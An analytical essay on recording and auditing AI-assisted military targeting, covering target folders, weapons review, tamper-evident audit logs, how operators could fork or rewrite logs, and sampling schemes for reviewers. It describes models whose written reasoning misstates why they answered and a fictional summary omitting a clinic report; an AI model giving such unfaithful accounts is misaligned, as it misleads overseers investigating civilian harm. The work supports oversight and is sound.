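Suppose instead that a drone crew spots a missile launcher driving away from the warehouse. The staff use dynamic targeting, a compressed process with six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. They still have to identify the launcher, check the law of war and the rules of engagement, estimate collateral damage and get approval.

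These targets can involve less paperwork, but the same legal standard applies. The 2018 publication says that staff may describe them in less detail before an attack. If one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapons, it allows "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process." The target development instruction states that in a crisis, forces may attack things that never went through standard target development or vetting.

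A judge advocate may give advice aloud on the operations floor or type it in a chat window. The best evidence afterward may be video, chat messages and radio recordings, as it was after the Kunduz strike. Staff may write the more formal documents only after the attack, when they already know the outcome.

Some launchers will already have a folder, because planners can prepare an "on-call" target in advance and wait for it to appear. Much of the evidence then exists before the launcher moves. The record is thinnest for a target that nobody expected. Software may also contribute most in these cases, because a computer-vision label might have first drawn attention to the vehicle. The 2018 publication says a fast, automated flow of information is even more critical for these targets than for planned ones, but it adds no requirement to save what the software showed.

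### Is decision-support software a weapon?

Target review normally examines an AI tool's output, such as a label or a summary. The tool's error rate is a matter for an earlier review. International law provides for one such review, weapons review, but it is disputed whether this applies to decision-support systems, which inform or recommend a decision that a person then makes.

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of new weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. Lawyers in the military services carry out many of these reviews.

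According to the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, military lawyers reviewing a weapon consider whether a specific rule bans it, whether it is designed to cause superfluous injury, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate. These questions work well for a new kind of bullet but are hard to apply to software that summarizes intelligence reports.

The main argument for leaving decision-support systems out of the legal review of means of warfare is that they don't injure anyone and a person still decides whether to attack. If everything that informs an attack were a means of warfare, lawyers would have to review maps, radios and spreadsheets too. RUSI points out that current systems help people with separate tasks rather than turning raw data into an approved target, so people can catch errors at several points.

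The argument for including targeting software starts from the words "means or method." The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol takes methods to include how a force uses its weapons, and software that finds, ranks and assigns targets can greatly change how they are used. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, counts the systems associated with a cyber weapon as means of warfare. By analogy, software that connects a target to a missile could count as well. CSIS quotes Stanley describing how Maven goes from identifying a target to a course of action and then to "actioning that target," all in one system, which makes Maven harder to compare with a map.

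Whether a tool needs a weapons review should probably depend on its task. A tool that summarizes diplomatic cables has little to do with weapons law, but one that nominates people or buildings for attack directly affects distinction, so its error rate matters even if no one calls it a weapon. Even if Article 36 doesn't apply, the duty to take feasible precautions does, and a commander can't judge how much to rely on a tool without knowing how it performs. The United States does not normally publish its weapons reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether its lawyers have reviewed Maven in this way.

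The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires legal review and testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems in its January 2023 version, and further testing if machine learning changes how they operate. But it excludes systems that are not weapon systems, so whether it covers a particular AI system still depends on how "weapon system" is defined.

Replacing the model, as the Pentagon did in Maven in 2026, makes any review harder to keep current. CSIS reports that Palantir says its software can work with many models, and that Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, promised the department would never again depend on just one. Having several suppliers protects the military if a company withdraws, but it also means the model can be replaced by one that makes different mistakes while the screen and workflow stay the same.

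The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews calls for a new review when a change alters a weapon's function or effects, and Pentagon policy covers modifications as well as new purchases. Neither says how that should work for a language model that a vendor updates every few months. A full legal review of every update would probably be too slow, and a single review of Maven would soon be out of date. Lawyers could instead approve a model version for named tasks, based on specific tests, and list the changes that require new tests. An update that only fixed the layout of a report could then go ahead without new tests, while a new model for identifying targets would have to pass them first.

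### What the published forms record about AI

None of this would help an investigator who could not tell whether a model had worked on a particular target. An appendix to the 2018 publication classes automation as decision-support technology and warns staff not to rely on it for targeting expertise. Its example is weather data that passes from one machine to another, where the person who receives the data may not know whether a forecaster ever reviewed it. Someone reading a paragraph in a target folder may likewise not know whether a person reviewed it.

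The table sets questions about AI use against the entries that the published instructions call for.

| Question about the target | What the published forms capture |
|---|---|
| Which reports and images support it? | Source references, with other material in the folder |
| Who wrote the entry? | A contact, which may be an organization and not a person |
| Did a model draft the target summary, and which version? | No dedicated entry |
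| Which sources did the model receive, and which did it leave out? | No dedicated entry |
| Did computer vision flag the object first? | No dedicated entry, though the images may be in the folder |
| How sure was anyone? | The analyst's confidence level, with no separate score from a model |
| Did a person check the text? | A quality review and any agency votes, but no record of edits |
| Did the lawyer use AI? | No dedicated entry |

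A careful analyst could still write all of this down, because the folder has an open section for related information and the database accepts analytical comments. But a standard text entry needs only a classification, a date and the statement, so an entry drafted by a model would look the same as one written by an analyst.

The list of sources can also mislead. It shows which reports support the final description, but an analyst could have added those references after a model wrote the text from a different set. This is a practical concern with Maven because, according to CSIS, its Maven Threads tool lets users analyze documents they upload themselves. An investigator who has only the folder may not know those documents were used unless someone added them to it.

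The forms are much more thorough about where the bomb should land than about what the target is. For each precise aimpoint, the target development instruction calls for a code for the method used to measure the coordinates, the source material, the time, the analyst and the person who checked the work. If the coordinates turn out to be wrong, staff must delete the aimpoint and create another with a new identifier rather than correct them. No comparable rule covers the sentence that describes a building as a fuel store, although an error there could lead to an accurate strike on the wrong target.

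## What would an AI audit trail have to record?

An AI log could supply much of what the target folder leaves out, provided that an investigator can match its entries to the folder. Even a complete record of a headquarters' prompts and answers is of little use if the investigator can't tell which ones concerned the building that was struck. An audit trail for an AI-assisted strike therefore has to record each exchange and link it to the target folder.

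Most publicly available designs for AI audit trails come from civilian research. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a log covering a model's history from selection through deployment to any later incident. In one of the paper's scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank has to find out which version and settings were in use that day and who had approved them. Many organizations would have to search configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads to find this out.

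*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that records single actions by AI agents. For each one, it logs the action the model proposed, the automatic rules that checked it, any human approval, what actually ran, what changed as a result, the sources involved, the software versions, and any other agent that requested the action.

The table combines the fields of both designs with some that would be needed when an analyst reads an AI summary, changes a few words and saves it in a target folder. Neither design was built around that situation.

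| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| User, role and unit | Who asked, and was this part of their job? |
| Time of each step | Did the answer appear before or after the commander approved the strike? |
| Full prompt | What did the model have to do, and under what instructions? |
| Documents retrieved | Did the model receive a report that contradicted its answer? |
| Sensor data | Which image or stretch of video lay behind a label? |
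| Model and version | Which system made the error, and where else was it in use? |
| Settings | Could a length limit, a search filter or a random element explain the answer? |
| Output as displayed | What did the user see? |
| Tool calls | Which searches or other steps did the software carry out by itself? |
| User's response | Did anyone open the sources, edit the text or reject it? |
| Strike identifier | Which target or attack did the answer feed into? |

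An audit trail has to record the full prompt, including the earlier conversation and any standing instructions that the platform adds before the user's question. An instruction limiting every answer to 100 words, for example, may explain why a report is missing from a summary.

For computer vision, the log must record the image frame, the label, the model's confidence score and the detector version. Labels can also pass between systems, as in a Palantir example from March 2026, described by CSIS, in which Maven received detections from an outside AI system and passed them to an AI agent that users could question. Unless each label carries its own identifier, the agent's log may contain the word "launcher" with no way to trace it to the original image.

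The user's response is the hardest field to interpret. Bindschaedler and colleagues record who approved an action, when, and what the approval screen showed. They recommend a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to that specific action. This would establish that an officer clicked "accept," but not that the officer read the text. The time between the text appearing and the click, along with a list of the documents the officer opened, would give a better indication of whether the officer read it.

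Targets already have unique numbers, which could serve as the strike identifier. However, an analyst may ask the AI about a building before it becomes a target, and one summary may end up in ten target folders. The software would have to link an AI answer to a target's number whenever someone saves the answer to that target's folder, and allow several links per answer. If the analyst reads the summary aloud or retypes it in a chat window, the link is lost.

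It also helps to store all this in separate fields instead of free text. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain log for the safety check on a destructive command and got 79 matches, only one of which was correct. A search by field returned only the correct entry. They planted the failure themselves and compared their design with a very basic log, so the gap would probably be smaller against a mature commercial system.

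### A clinic with an old label

The following case is fictional, but the task is common. A source in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* said the military mainly used Claude to sift through and summarize large numbers of intelligence reports.

An analyst is preparing a target folder for Building 12, which a military database has listed as a communications center since 2019. In January 2026, a civil affairs team reported that a clinic had opened there. A complete log of the night of the strike might contain these entries:

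| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 02:10:04 | The analyst asks an AI assistant to summarize the current use of Building 12. |
| 02:10:06 | The assistant searches two databases and retrieves five documents: the 2019 entry, three later reports that cite it, and the January report about the clinic. |
| 02:10:19 | The model answers that four sources identify the building as an active communications center. It does not mention the clinic. |
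| 02:11:02 | The analyst opens the 2019 entry and no other document. |
| 02:11:40 | The analyst changes "four sources identify" to "multiple sources confirm" and saves the text in the target folder. |
| 03:25:10 | Another officer copies the sentence into the commander's target brief. |
| 03:50:32 | The commander approves the strike. |

An investigator can establish from this log that the military had the correct information and that the model received it. Three of the four sources had copied their label from the fourth, so they amounted to one source. The analyst opened only the oldest document, made the text sound more certain, and saved it 81 seconds after it appeared. The commander never saw any reference to a clinic.

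Now suppose that the only surviving record is the target folder, with the final sentence, four references that all agree, and the analyst's name. An investigator would probably conclude that the database was out of date and that everyone had relied on it in good faith. The investigator would recommend correcting the entry for Building 12, and the assistant would keep leaving contrary reports out of other summaries.

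A log of prompts and answers without the sources would be misleading in a different way. It would show a sensible question and a confident wrong answer, so the model would seem to be at fault. But the search could have missed the January report, perhaps because the analyst's account had no access to civil affairs data, and then a better model would have made the same mistake. The analyst could also have deleted a sentence about the clinic from the model's draft. Each of these failures would leave the same text in the folder but need a different remedy.

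The complete log would also let staff look for similar errors. They could find every summary that relied on the 2019 entry, or every target folder with text from the same model version, and check the ones that commanders had not yet acted on.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

The people who run a log may have reasons to alter it after a bad strike. Tamper-evident logging can make the alteration visible, though it can't prevent it. It relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint of fixed length (32 bytes for SHA-256, a common choice). Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same fingerprint as the first.

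*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, sets out a simple way to link log entries:

1. The software numbers the first entry and calculates a fingerprint from a fixed starting value, the number and the entry's content.
2. It stores that fingerprint in the second entry, and calculates the second entry's fingerprint from the first fingerprint, the new number and the new content.
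3. It repeats this for every later entry, so each fingerprint depends on everything before it.
4. An auditor recalculates the whole chain from the start. The first mismatch marks the place where someone changed or removed an entry.

Written as a formula, with H for the hash function, fingerprint(n) = H(fingerprint(n − 1), n, content(n)).

Suppose someone removes the January report from the 02:10:06 entry. The entry no longer matches its fingerprint. If they calculate a new fingerprint, it doesn't match the copy in the next entry, so they have to change that entry too, and so on to the end of the log. But an administrator with full control could quickly recalculate all the fingerprints and produce a chain with no mismatches.

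The defense is to regularly deposit the log's latest fingerprint somewhere the administrator can't reach, so that an auditor can compare the log with the deposit. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that without such a deposit, a log that nobody is supposed to edit still requires trust in whoever operates it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these protections by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught nine out of ten edits and deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because no later entry existed to reveal them. The researchers fixed this by also taking a combined fingerprint of every 100 entries. Only the outside deposit revealed a forked log, in which the operator keeps two versions that each pass every internal check.

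The software builds the combined fingerprint by repeatedly joining fingerprints in pairs until one remains. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets an auditor verify one entry out of 100 using about seven other fingerprints, without reading the other 99 entries. The prototype can also encrypt each entry with its own key. A military could therefore show an investigator the entries for one strike and prove that they belong to the original log without revealing the rest.

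The prototype puts its deposits on a public blockchain. That is probably a poor choice for a military, because with one deposit per 100 actions, anyone could count the deposits and estimate how busy a headquarters was. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and accept that an outside timestamping service may be simpler where the parties have agreed on an auditor. A separate office, such as an inspector general's, could collect the fingerprints at fixed times.

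These safeguards do not cover information that never entered the log. If an analyst uses a tool outside the logging system, the exchange will be missing from the log even though the chain is intact. An intruder who controls the computer can also add false entries with valid fingerprints.

A fingerprint also can't restore lost content. When data gets old, aiAuthZ erases the encrypted text, keeps the fingerprints and logs the erasure. This is a sensible compromise between privacy and record-keeping in an office, but after a strike it could leave investigators with proof that a summary existed and no way to read it. A military would therefore need to suspend erasure as soon as it learned of possible civilian harm.

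### Why a rerun or an explanation can't replace the log

Rerunning the same prompt can give a different answer. A language model writes one token at a time, calculating how likely each possible next token is, and the software usually chooses among the likely ones partly at random. If the model has a 70 percent chance of mentioning the clinic, about three runs in ten will leave it out.

Switching off the random choice reduces the variation but may not remove it. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the total. On a machine that kept only three digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right would give 100, because rounding removes each 0.4. Adding the two small numbers first would give 101. In a large model, the order can depend on how many other requests the hardware is processing at that moment. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference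 can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this usually slows the model.

The bigger difficulty after a strike is that the model's inputs will have changed. Analysts may have corrected the database, new reports will have come in, and administrators may have rewritten the standing instructions. The model may also no longer be available.

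Anthropic's Claude models, for example, are static once deployed. Neither side disputed this in the lawsuit Anthropic brought after the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk and banned its products. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which found the designation unlawful in August, also lists as undisputed that Anthropic can only replace a deployed model with a new one, not update it like ordinary software. A copy saved in February would therefore still be the same model today.

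The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its components in March to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, and Vincent reported in September that Maven had already switched away from them. The Pentagon has not said publicly whether it kept a copy of the removed products for investigators, and the Federal Records Act would not normally require one.

If the model and the original sources survive, investigators can use reruns to test how reliable the tool is. For example, they could run the Building 12 prompt 200 times. If 60 of the answers left out the clinic, they would know that the tool was unreliable for this kind of question. They would still need the log to find out which answer the analyst received.

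Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This text may not accurately record how the model reached the result, even though it dates from the night itself, unlike an explanation that investigators request later. The model generates it in the same way as the rest of its output, and it may leave out something that influenced the answer or include something that didn't. For example, the model might write that it rejected the January report on Building 12 as unreliable, when the real cause was that three other documents repeated the old label.

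Investigators can sometimes use the log to disprove a stated reason. If the reasoning cites a satellite image and the log contains no image, the model made it up. But the log can't confirm a stated reason, because a model can receive an image, mention it and still base its answer on something else. To find out which inputs affected the answer, investigators would have to change one input at a time and compare many runs. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that audit trails in general can establish the order of events but not what caused them.

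Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their log. They argue that it varies between providers and versions and raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and that some providers' contracts may forbid customers from logging it. There is a good case for an exception for strikes. If the analyst saw the reasoning on screen, it may have persuaded them, so it belongs in the log as part of the output.

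### Storage is cheap for text and harder for everything else

The text would be easy to store. At Ask Sage's rate of about 3.7 characters per token, the 20 billion tokens of Maven's peak day come to 74 billion characters. Plain English text takes one byte per character, so that is about 74 gigabytes, less than the storage on many phones. If all 38 days of the campaign had matched the peak, the total would have been about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

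The real figure could differ somewhat. Maven's models may divide text into tokens differently, and Persian and Arabic letters normally take up two bytes each. But much of the text would be documents that agents had reread, and a log could store each document once and refer to it afterward.

The extra fields would add little storage or delay. The prototype by Bindschaedler and colleagues uses 512 bytes per entry, so 40 million short exchanges would add about 20 gigabytes. Recording a typical entry takes about 48 millionths of a second, far less than a model takes to answer.

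Imagery takes up much more space than text. A video stream at 5 megabits per second, a modest rate for high definition, produces 54 gigabytes a day, so two drones could produce more data than all the text from Maven's busiest day. CSIS cites a 2022 estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of images from the satellites of one company, Maxar, and the military collects far more imagery than Maxar does.

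A log could keep only the frames that the software analyzed or a user viewed, with a reference to the original, instead of a second copy of all this footage. But someone has to set that rule before a strike, when nobody knows which footage will matter. For example, the only clip that shows patients walking into Building 12 may be one that no one opened.

Databases pose a different problem because their contents change. A reference to the 2019 entry works only until an analyst corrects it. A fingerprint would prove that the entry had changed, but it couldn't restore the old wording. The log needs either a copy of each entry the model received or a database that keeps every past version. More than 179 sources feed Maven, and each may have its own deletion rules, so arranging this could take far more work than buying storage.

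Some units also operate without a reliable connection. A team under radio jamming might run a small model on a laptop and upload its log days later. Until then, no outside office has the latest fingerprints, so someone could rewrite the log unnoticed. If the laptop is destroyed, the only copy of the log is lost. And if the laptop's clock runs two minutes fast, a warning it logged just before an approval recorded on another system may appear to have come after it.

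Classification levels may be the hardest part. An analyst on a top-secret network might use AI to summarize intercepted calls, then pass a less sensitive version to planners on a secret network. The audit trail has to link the two versions, although even the existence of the intercepts may be too sensitive to record on the planners' network.

Ojewale and colleagues propose that companies unwilling to share their raw logs instead publish a signed pointer to the relevant entry, with a few harmless details and a fingerprint. A strike file on the secret network could carry a similar pointer, and an investigator with the right clearance could follow it to the entry on the other network. If the fingerprint covers a short text, such as a single sentence, someone could guess likely sentences and calculate their fingerprints until one matched. Designers can prevent this by adding a long random value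 to the text before taking the fingerprint and keeping that value secret.

### Who holds the logs?

The military, Palantir, the cloud provider, or the model developer could hold parts of the record. Public documents don't establish who keeps which parts for Maven. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, notes that Palantir owns the system and licenses it to the Army. That doesn't necessarily mean Palantir owns the logs.

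*Audit logs*, part of Palantir's general product documentation, describes logs that become available within about 15 minutes and that customers can export to their own systems. Maven may work differently, but with logs like these a command could have its own copy before most strikes came into question. But the documentation presents the logs mainly as a tool for security teams. A log designed to catch intruders might record that an analyst opened a report but omit the text of an AI answer.

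According to Palantir's *Monitor audit logs*, the system only adds entries and never overwrites them, but customers can work with Palantir's support staff to remove information for legal reasons. Removal can be justified, for example when secret material ends up in the wrong log, but an investigator would want to know about every removal and who requested it.

The cloud host and the model maker may not have backup copies of prompts and answers. Palantir's *AIP security and privacy* states that companies hosting outside models can't see customers' prompts or answers and that their services discard the data once an answer is complete. This protects secrets, but there is probably no record of an exchange unless the customer or Palantir saves it.

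The model makers' own statements vary. The court order in Anthropic's case lists as undisputed that the company can't view the Pentagon's prompts and can't access, alter or shut down a deployed model. Anthropic's limits on military use exist only in the contract, and it can't enforce them technically. The company had told a federal appeals court much the same in April, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). It had an interest in saying so, because the Pentagon had called it a security risk partly on the theory that it could interfere with its models during operations. But the government offered no evidence to the contrary and backed away from that theory.

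The order also says that the government version of Claude includes a monitor that assigns a risk score to each prompt and saves it. Anthropic can't read the scores, so they must be stored somewhere on the customer's side. A score could help confirm that an exchange took place, though it wouldn't reveal what an analyst asked. The Pentagon and cloud providers also test each new Claude model before releasing it to users, without Anthropic's supervision, so the government should have access to test results for the version in use on a given day.

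The Next Web's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked in June about the school strike in Minab and said he didn't know what role Claude had played, if any. He also said he thought the principle of a human making the final decision had been obeyed. The Next Web objects that he couldn't know this without knowing how the military had used the model. That seems right, and the court's findings suggest that he had no way to check.

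OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that its models run only in the cloud, behind safety software it operates, and that its classifiers let it verify independently that the Pentagon respects its limits. Engineers and researchers with security clearances would also be involved. These checks require at least automated access to prompts or answers, and they could leave a second set of records outside the military's control. The post does not explain what data the classifiers save or who could release it to an investigator.

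It's also unclear whether those terms apply to Maven, where ChatGPT presumably runs through Palantir's platform. Palantir says no employee of an outside host can see prompts. That is compatible with OpenAI's account only if the classifiers work without staff reading the text, or if Maven has a separate arrangement.

Google appears to have accepted less control than OpenAI. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a report that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI kept full discretion over its own. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that the contract gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making." That clause is about authority over decisions, so it doesn't show whether Google can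 see any prompts or keeps logs.

The military is the most plausible holder of the full record, because it has the clearances and the strike files. It would need contracts that guarantee it the complete logs, even after it changes vendors, in a format it can read without the vendor's software. Toh reports that Congress's annual defense bill for 2026 directs intelligence agencies to draft model contract terms on technical data rights but does not require them to use those terms.

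If only the military kept the log, the institution under investigation would hold the evidence. An office outside the chain of command could make AI logs as hard to dispute as the Kunduz recordings by collecting a 32-byte fingerprint of each command's log every hour. That comes to 768 bytes per command per day, and the office would not have to read any prompts.

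## How much of the log can anyone check?

Hourly fingerprints would let an outside office show that nobody had altered a log, but not whether the answers in it were right. Somebody has to read the answers, and usually their sources, to judge that.

The full log is too long for people to read. At three-quarters of a word per token, the 20 billion tokens of Maven's peak day come to about 15 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute gets through 120,000 words in eight hours, so it would take 125,000 people, more than Maven's roughly 100,000 users, to read that day's log in one eight-hour shift.

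Reading speed makes little difference to this result. *How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, which would raise the total to about 131,000 readers. Repetition matters much more, because agents reread the same documents many times. If nine-tenths of the text were repeats and software could strip them out, 12,500 readers would be enough. Reading a normal day's traffic on the top-secret network, which Terrill gives as 1.5 billion words, would take about the same number.

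Checking an answer takes longer than reading it. A 500-token exchange takes a minute and a half to read, but to find out whether a summary left something out, a reviewer has to open the reports it summarizes. If each check takes five minutes on average, checking the 40 million short exchanges that could make up the peak day would take more than 400,000 reviewers.

### Random samples and the rule of three

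Reviewers can estimate how common faults are by checking a random sample of the log. If they checked 3,000 of the 40 million exchanges, chosen at random, and found no faults, the log could still contain tens of thousands of them.

When a sample contains no faults, statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the fault rate could still be. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder written for surgeons, takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If none of n patients suffers a complication, doctors can be 95 percent confident that the risk is at most 3 in n. For 3,000 faultless exchanges, the limit is 0.1 percent, which still allows 40,000 faulty exchanges among 40 million.

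The rule follows from a calculation. If a fraction p of all exchanges is faulty, a random exchange has a 1 − p chance of being sound, and n random exchanges have a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of all being sound. The limit is the value of p at which that second chance is 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The size of the log barely affects the maximum fault rate, as a percentage, that a sample can establish. A sample of 3,000 exchanges with no faults gives a limit of 0.1 percent whether the log holds 400,000 exchanges or 40 million, but 0.1 percent of the larger log is a hundred times as many faults. To show that a log of 40 million contained no more than 40 faulty exchanges, reviewers would need to check 3 million and find no faults. At five minutes per exchange, that would take over 31,000 people a full working day.

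The rule also assumes that reviewers recognize every fault they see. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 0.2 percent, or 80,000 exchanges.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that outside knowledge is most valuable when a sample shows no faults. Suppose earlier tests had shown that a model omits contrary evidence from 1 percent of its summaries. A sample of 3,000 should then contain about 30 such omissions, and reviewers who found none should probably suspect their own checking. They also warn that basing later decisions on a cautious upper limit can backfire. A commander who treated an upper limit of 0.1 percent as the likely fault rate might give up a tool whose true rate was far lower.

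### Checking by consequence

A random sample is as likely to include a wrong date in a travel memo as a summary that leaves out a clinic. Suppose 200 of the 40 million exchanges contained an error serious enough to lead to a strike on civilians. A random sample of 3,000 would have a 1.5 percent chance of including at least one of them.

Reviewers can find many more of the serious faults by checking a larger share of the exchanges that could do the most harm. They can still estimate the overall fault rate if they record each exchange's chance of selection. If they checked one in 400 exchanges in a group, each fault they found there counts as 400 in the estimate, while a fault from a group they checked completely counts as one.

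The table gives a worked example of a three-tier scheme. It assumes 340 targets a day, the average for the Iran campaign, and 50 short exchanges per target. The figures for exchanges per target and intelligence summaries (2 million) are illustrative, because the Pentagon has not published either number.

| Tier | Exchanges a day | What the military keeps | What reviewers check | Reviewers needed |
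|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked to a strike | 17,000 | Everything, for as long as the strike file | All, at 5 minutes each | About 180 |
| Other intelligence summaries | 2 million | Everything, for several years | 5,000 at random, at 5 minutes each | About 50 |
| Office work | About 38 million | Prompts and answers, for a few months | 3,000 at random, at 1 minute each | About 6 |

A large military could realistically assign about 240 reviewers. If it couldn't spare that many during a campaign, it could review some of the top-tier entries immediately and the rest later, as long as it kept them all.

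If each target also involved one agentic task of a million tokens, the top tier would grow by 255 million words a day and need over 2,000 more readers. Reviewers would probably have to check the final output against its sources and read the intermediate steps only if something looked wrong.

The weak point of the scheme is the link between an exchange and a strike. Suppose an analyst asks in January for an overview of government buildings in a district, and the answer wrongly calls Building 12 an active communications center. Nobody has proposed attacking the building, so it has no target number and the exchange goes into the middle tier. Six weeks later, another analyst reads the overview and opens a target folder for Building 12. The January exchange is not linked to any strike that follows, and it had only a 1 in 400 chance of being reviewed.

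Software could reduce this problem by searching older exchanges whenever an analyst opens a target folder. It could look for the building's name, coordinates and database number, and move any matches into the top tier. That would work only if the military had kept the older exchanges, and it would miss an overview that described the district without naming the building. Reviewers could trace a few targets back by hand each month to find out how often the software missed a link.

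### What auditors find in other fields

Two US audit regimes publish enough detail for a comparison. The Department of Justice checks how the FBI searches intercepted communications, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025) covers a year of those checks. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and its *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) gives the findings for one of the four largest firms.

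| What the auditors checked | How they chose it | Number checked | Number with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI searches labeled "U.S. person" | All of them | 9,089 | 127 (1.4%) |
| Other FBI searches, across the bureau | At random | 498 | 4 (0.8%) |
| Other FBI searches, at 18 field offices and one headquarters division | Office by office | 10,667 | 149 (1.4%) |
| Company audits by Deloitte | Mostly by risk | 64 | 3 (4.7%) |

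The percentages can't serve as a benchmark for AI because the faults are too different. Many of the FBI's faults were typing errors or missing approvals, which are easier to spot than an omission from a summary. The method auditors used to find them is more useful than the percentages.

The FBI searches involve communications that agencies collected under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which let them target foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. Searches for Americans in this material had to meet stricter rules. Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but existing court orders remain in effect until they expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that some members of Congress were trying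 in mid-November to revive Section 702 through the annual defense bill.

Justice Department lawyers could check every search labeled "U.S. person" because there were so few. The number had fallen from 2.96 million in the year to November 2021, when one cyber investigation inflated it, to 57,094 two years later. The lawyers began full review in April 2024 and checked 9,089 searches over the next year, about 25 a day. According to *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), an official fact sheet, they were still checking every such search this March, and 98.9 percent of searches complied with the rules.

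Even this volume strained the FBI's auditors, who were also reviewing the same searches. Their national security unit had three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen posts vacant. Witnesses told the inspector general that "audit fatigue" might be discouraging staff from running useful searches, although nobody had studied why the number of searches fell. If a military made review of AI use too burdensome, staff could likewise avoid useful queries or turn to tools that keep no log.

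The FBI's experience also shows how a system based on labels can fail. Lawyers checked 11,165 searches labeled as not involving Americans and found that 66 had the wrong label and should have gone to full review. One user following outdated guidance accounted for 37 of them. Even an error rate of 0.6 percent matters when the unlabeled group is huge. If 0.6 percent of Maven's 40 million exchanges had influenced a strike without being linked to it, that would be 240,000 exchanges, compared with 17,000 in the top tier.

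In August 2024, the lawyers learned of a filter that let FBI staff pick out one participant's communications. They concluded that each use counted as a search, but the system had never recorded these searches. The lawyers thought that most would have met the legal standard. Just Security's *Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* correctly objects that without those records, the FBI's true compliance rate is unknown, since the 98.6 percent rate covers only labeled searches. A similar gap could arise in Maven if a new feature called a model without writing to the log.

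Financial inspectors rely much more on risk. The PCAOB chose 48 of the 64 Deloitte audits because it thought they were more likely to contain serious errors. It chose another 12 at random, and a special team chose the other four to look at emerging topics. All three seriously deficient audits were among the 48 chosen for risk.

Twelve clean audits don't show that the rest of Deloitte's work was sound. By the rule of three, they are compatible with a deficiency rate of up to about 25 percent. The PCAOB cautions that its selection is not representative and that inspectors read only part of each audit. Its *2026 Inspection Procedures* (2026) adds that inspections are not designed to find every deficiency even in the audits under review.

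Selecting by risk doesn't always find more faults. In 2023, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in nine of the 42 Deloitte audits it had chosen by risk and in three of the 14 it had chosen in other ways, which is 21 percent of each group. The samples are small, but the result suggests that reviewers of AI logs should always include some random selections. Without them, reviewers might not discover that the most dangerous errors were coming from a tier they had considered safe.

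A low fault rate can also mean that inspectors have become less strict. Across the four largest US audit firms, the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies fell from 26 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of the latest drop happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. It suggests that a weakened regulator, the PCAOB, explains the drop better than a sudden improvement at all four firms, since the government had replaced most of its board and cut its budget. The post calls this speculation because the process is confidential.

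Inspectors still found faults outside the four largest firms. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports deficiency rates of 34 and 33 percent at the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton. For audits of brokerages, the rate was 66 percent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). These rates count against the idea that inspectors had become lax in general, but they could still have been lenient with the four largest firms.

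A military could test its reviewers by secretly adding exchanges with known errors to the ones they check. If reviewers caught 30 of 50, commanders would know to treat a clean sample with caution, and statisticians could raise the limit from the rule of three.

### Sorting the log with software

Software can go through the whole log and pick out entries for people to check first. Some of this doesn't require AI. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends starting with basic statistics, such as the length of each conversation, and with searches for particular words. For target folders, a rule could flag any summary that fails to cite a document the model had retrieved. That rule would have caught the missing clinic report at Building 12, but it would also flag many summaries that had left out a document for good reason.

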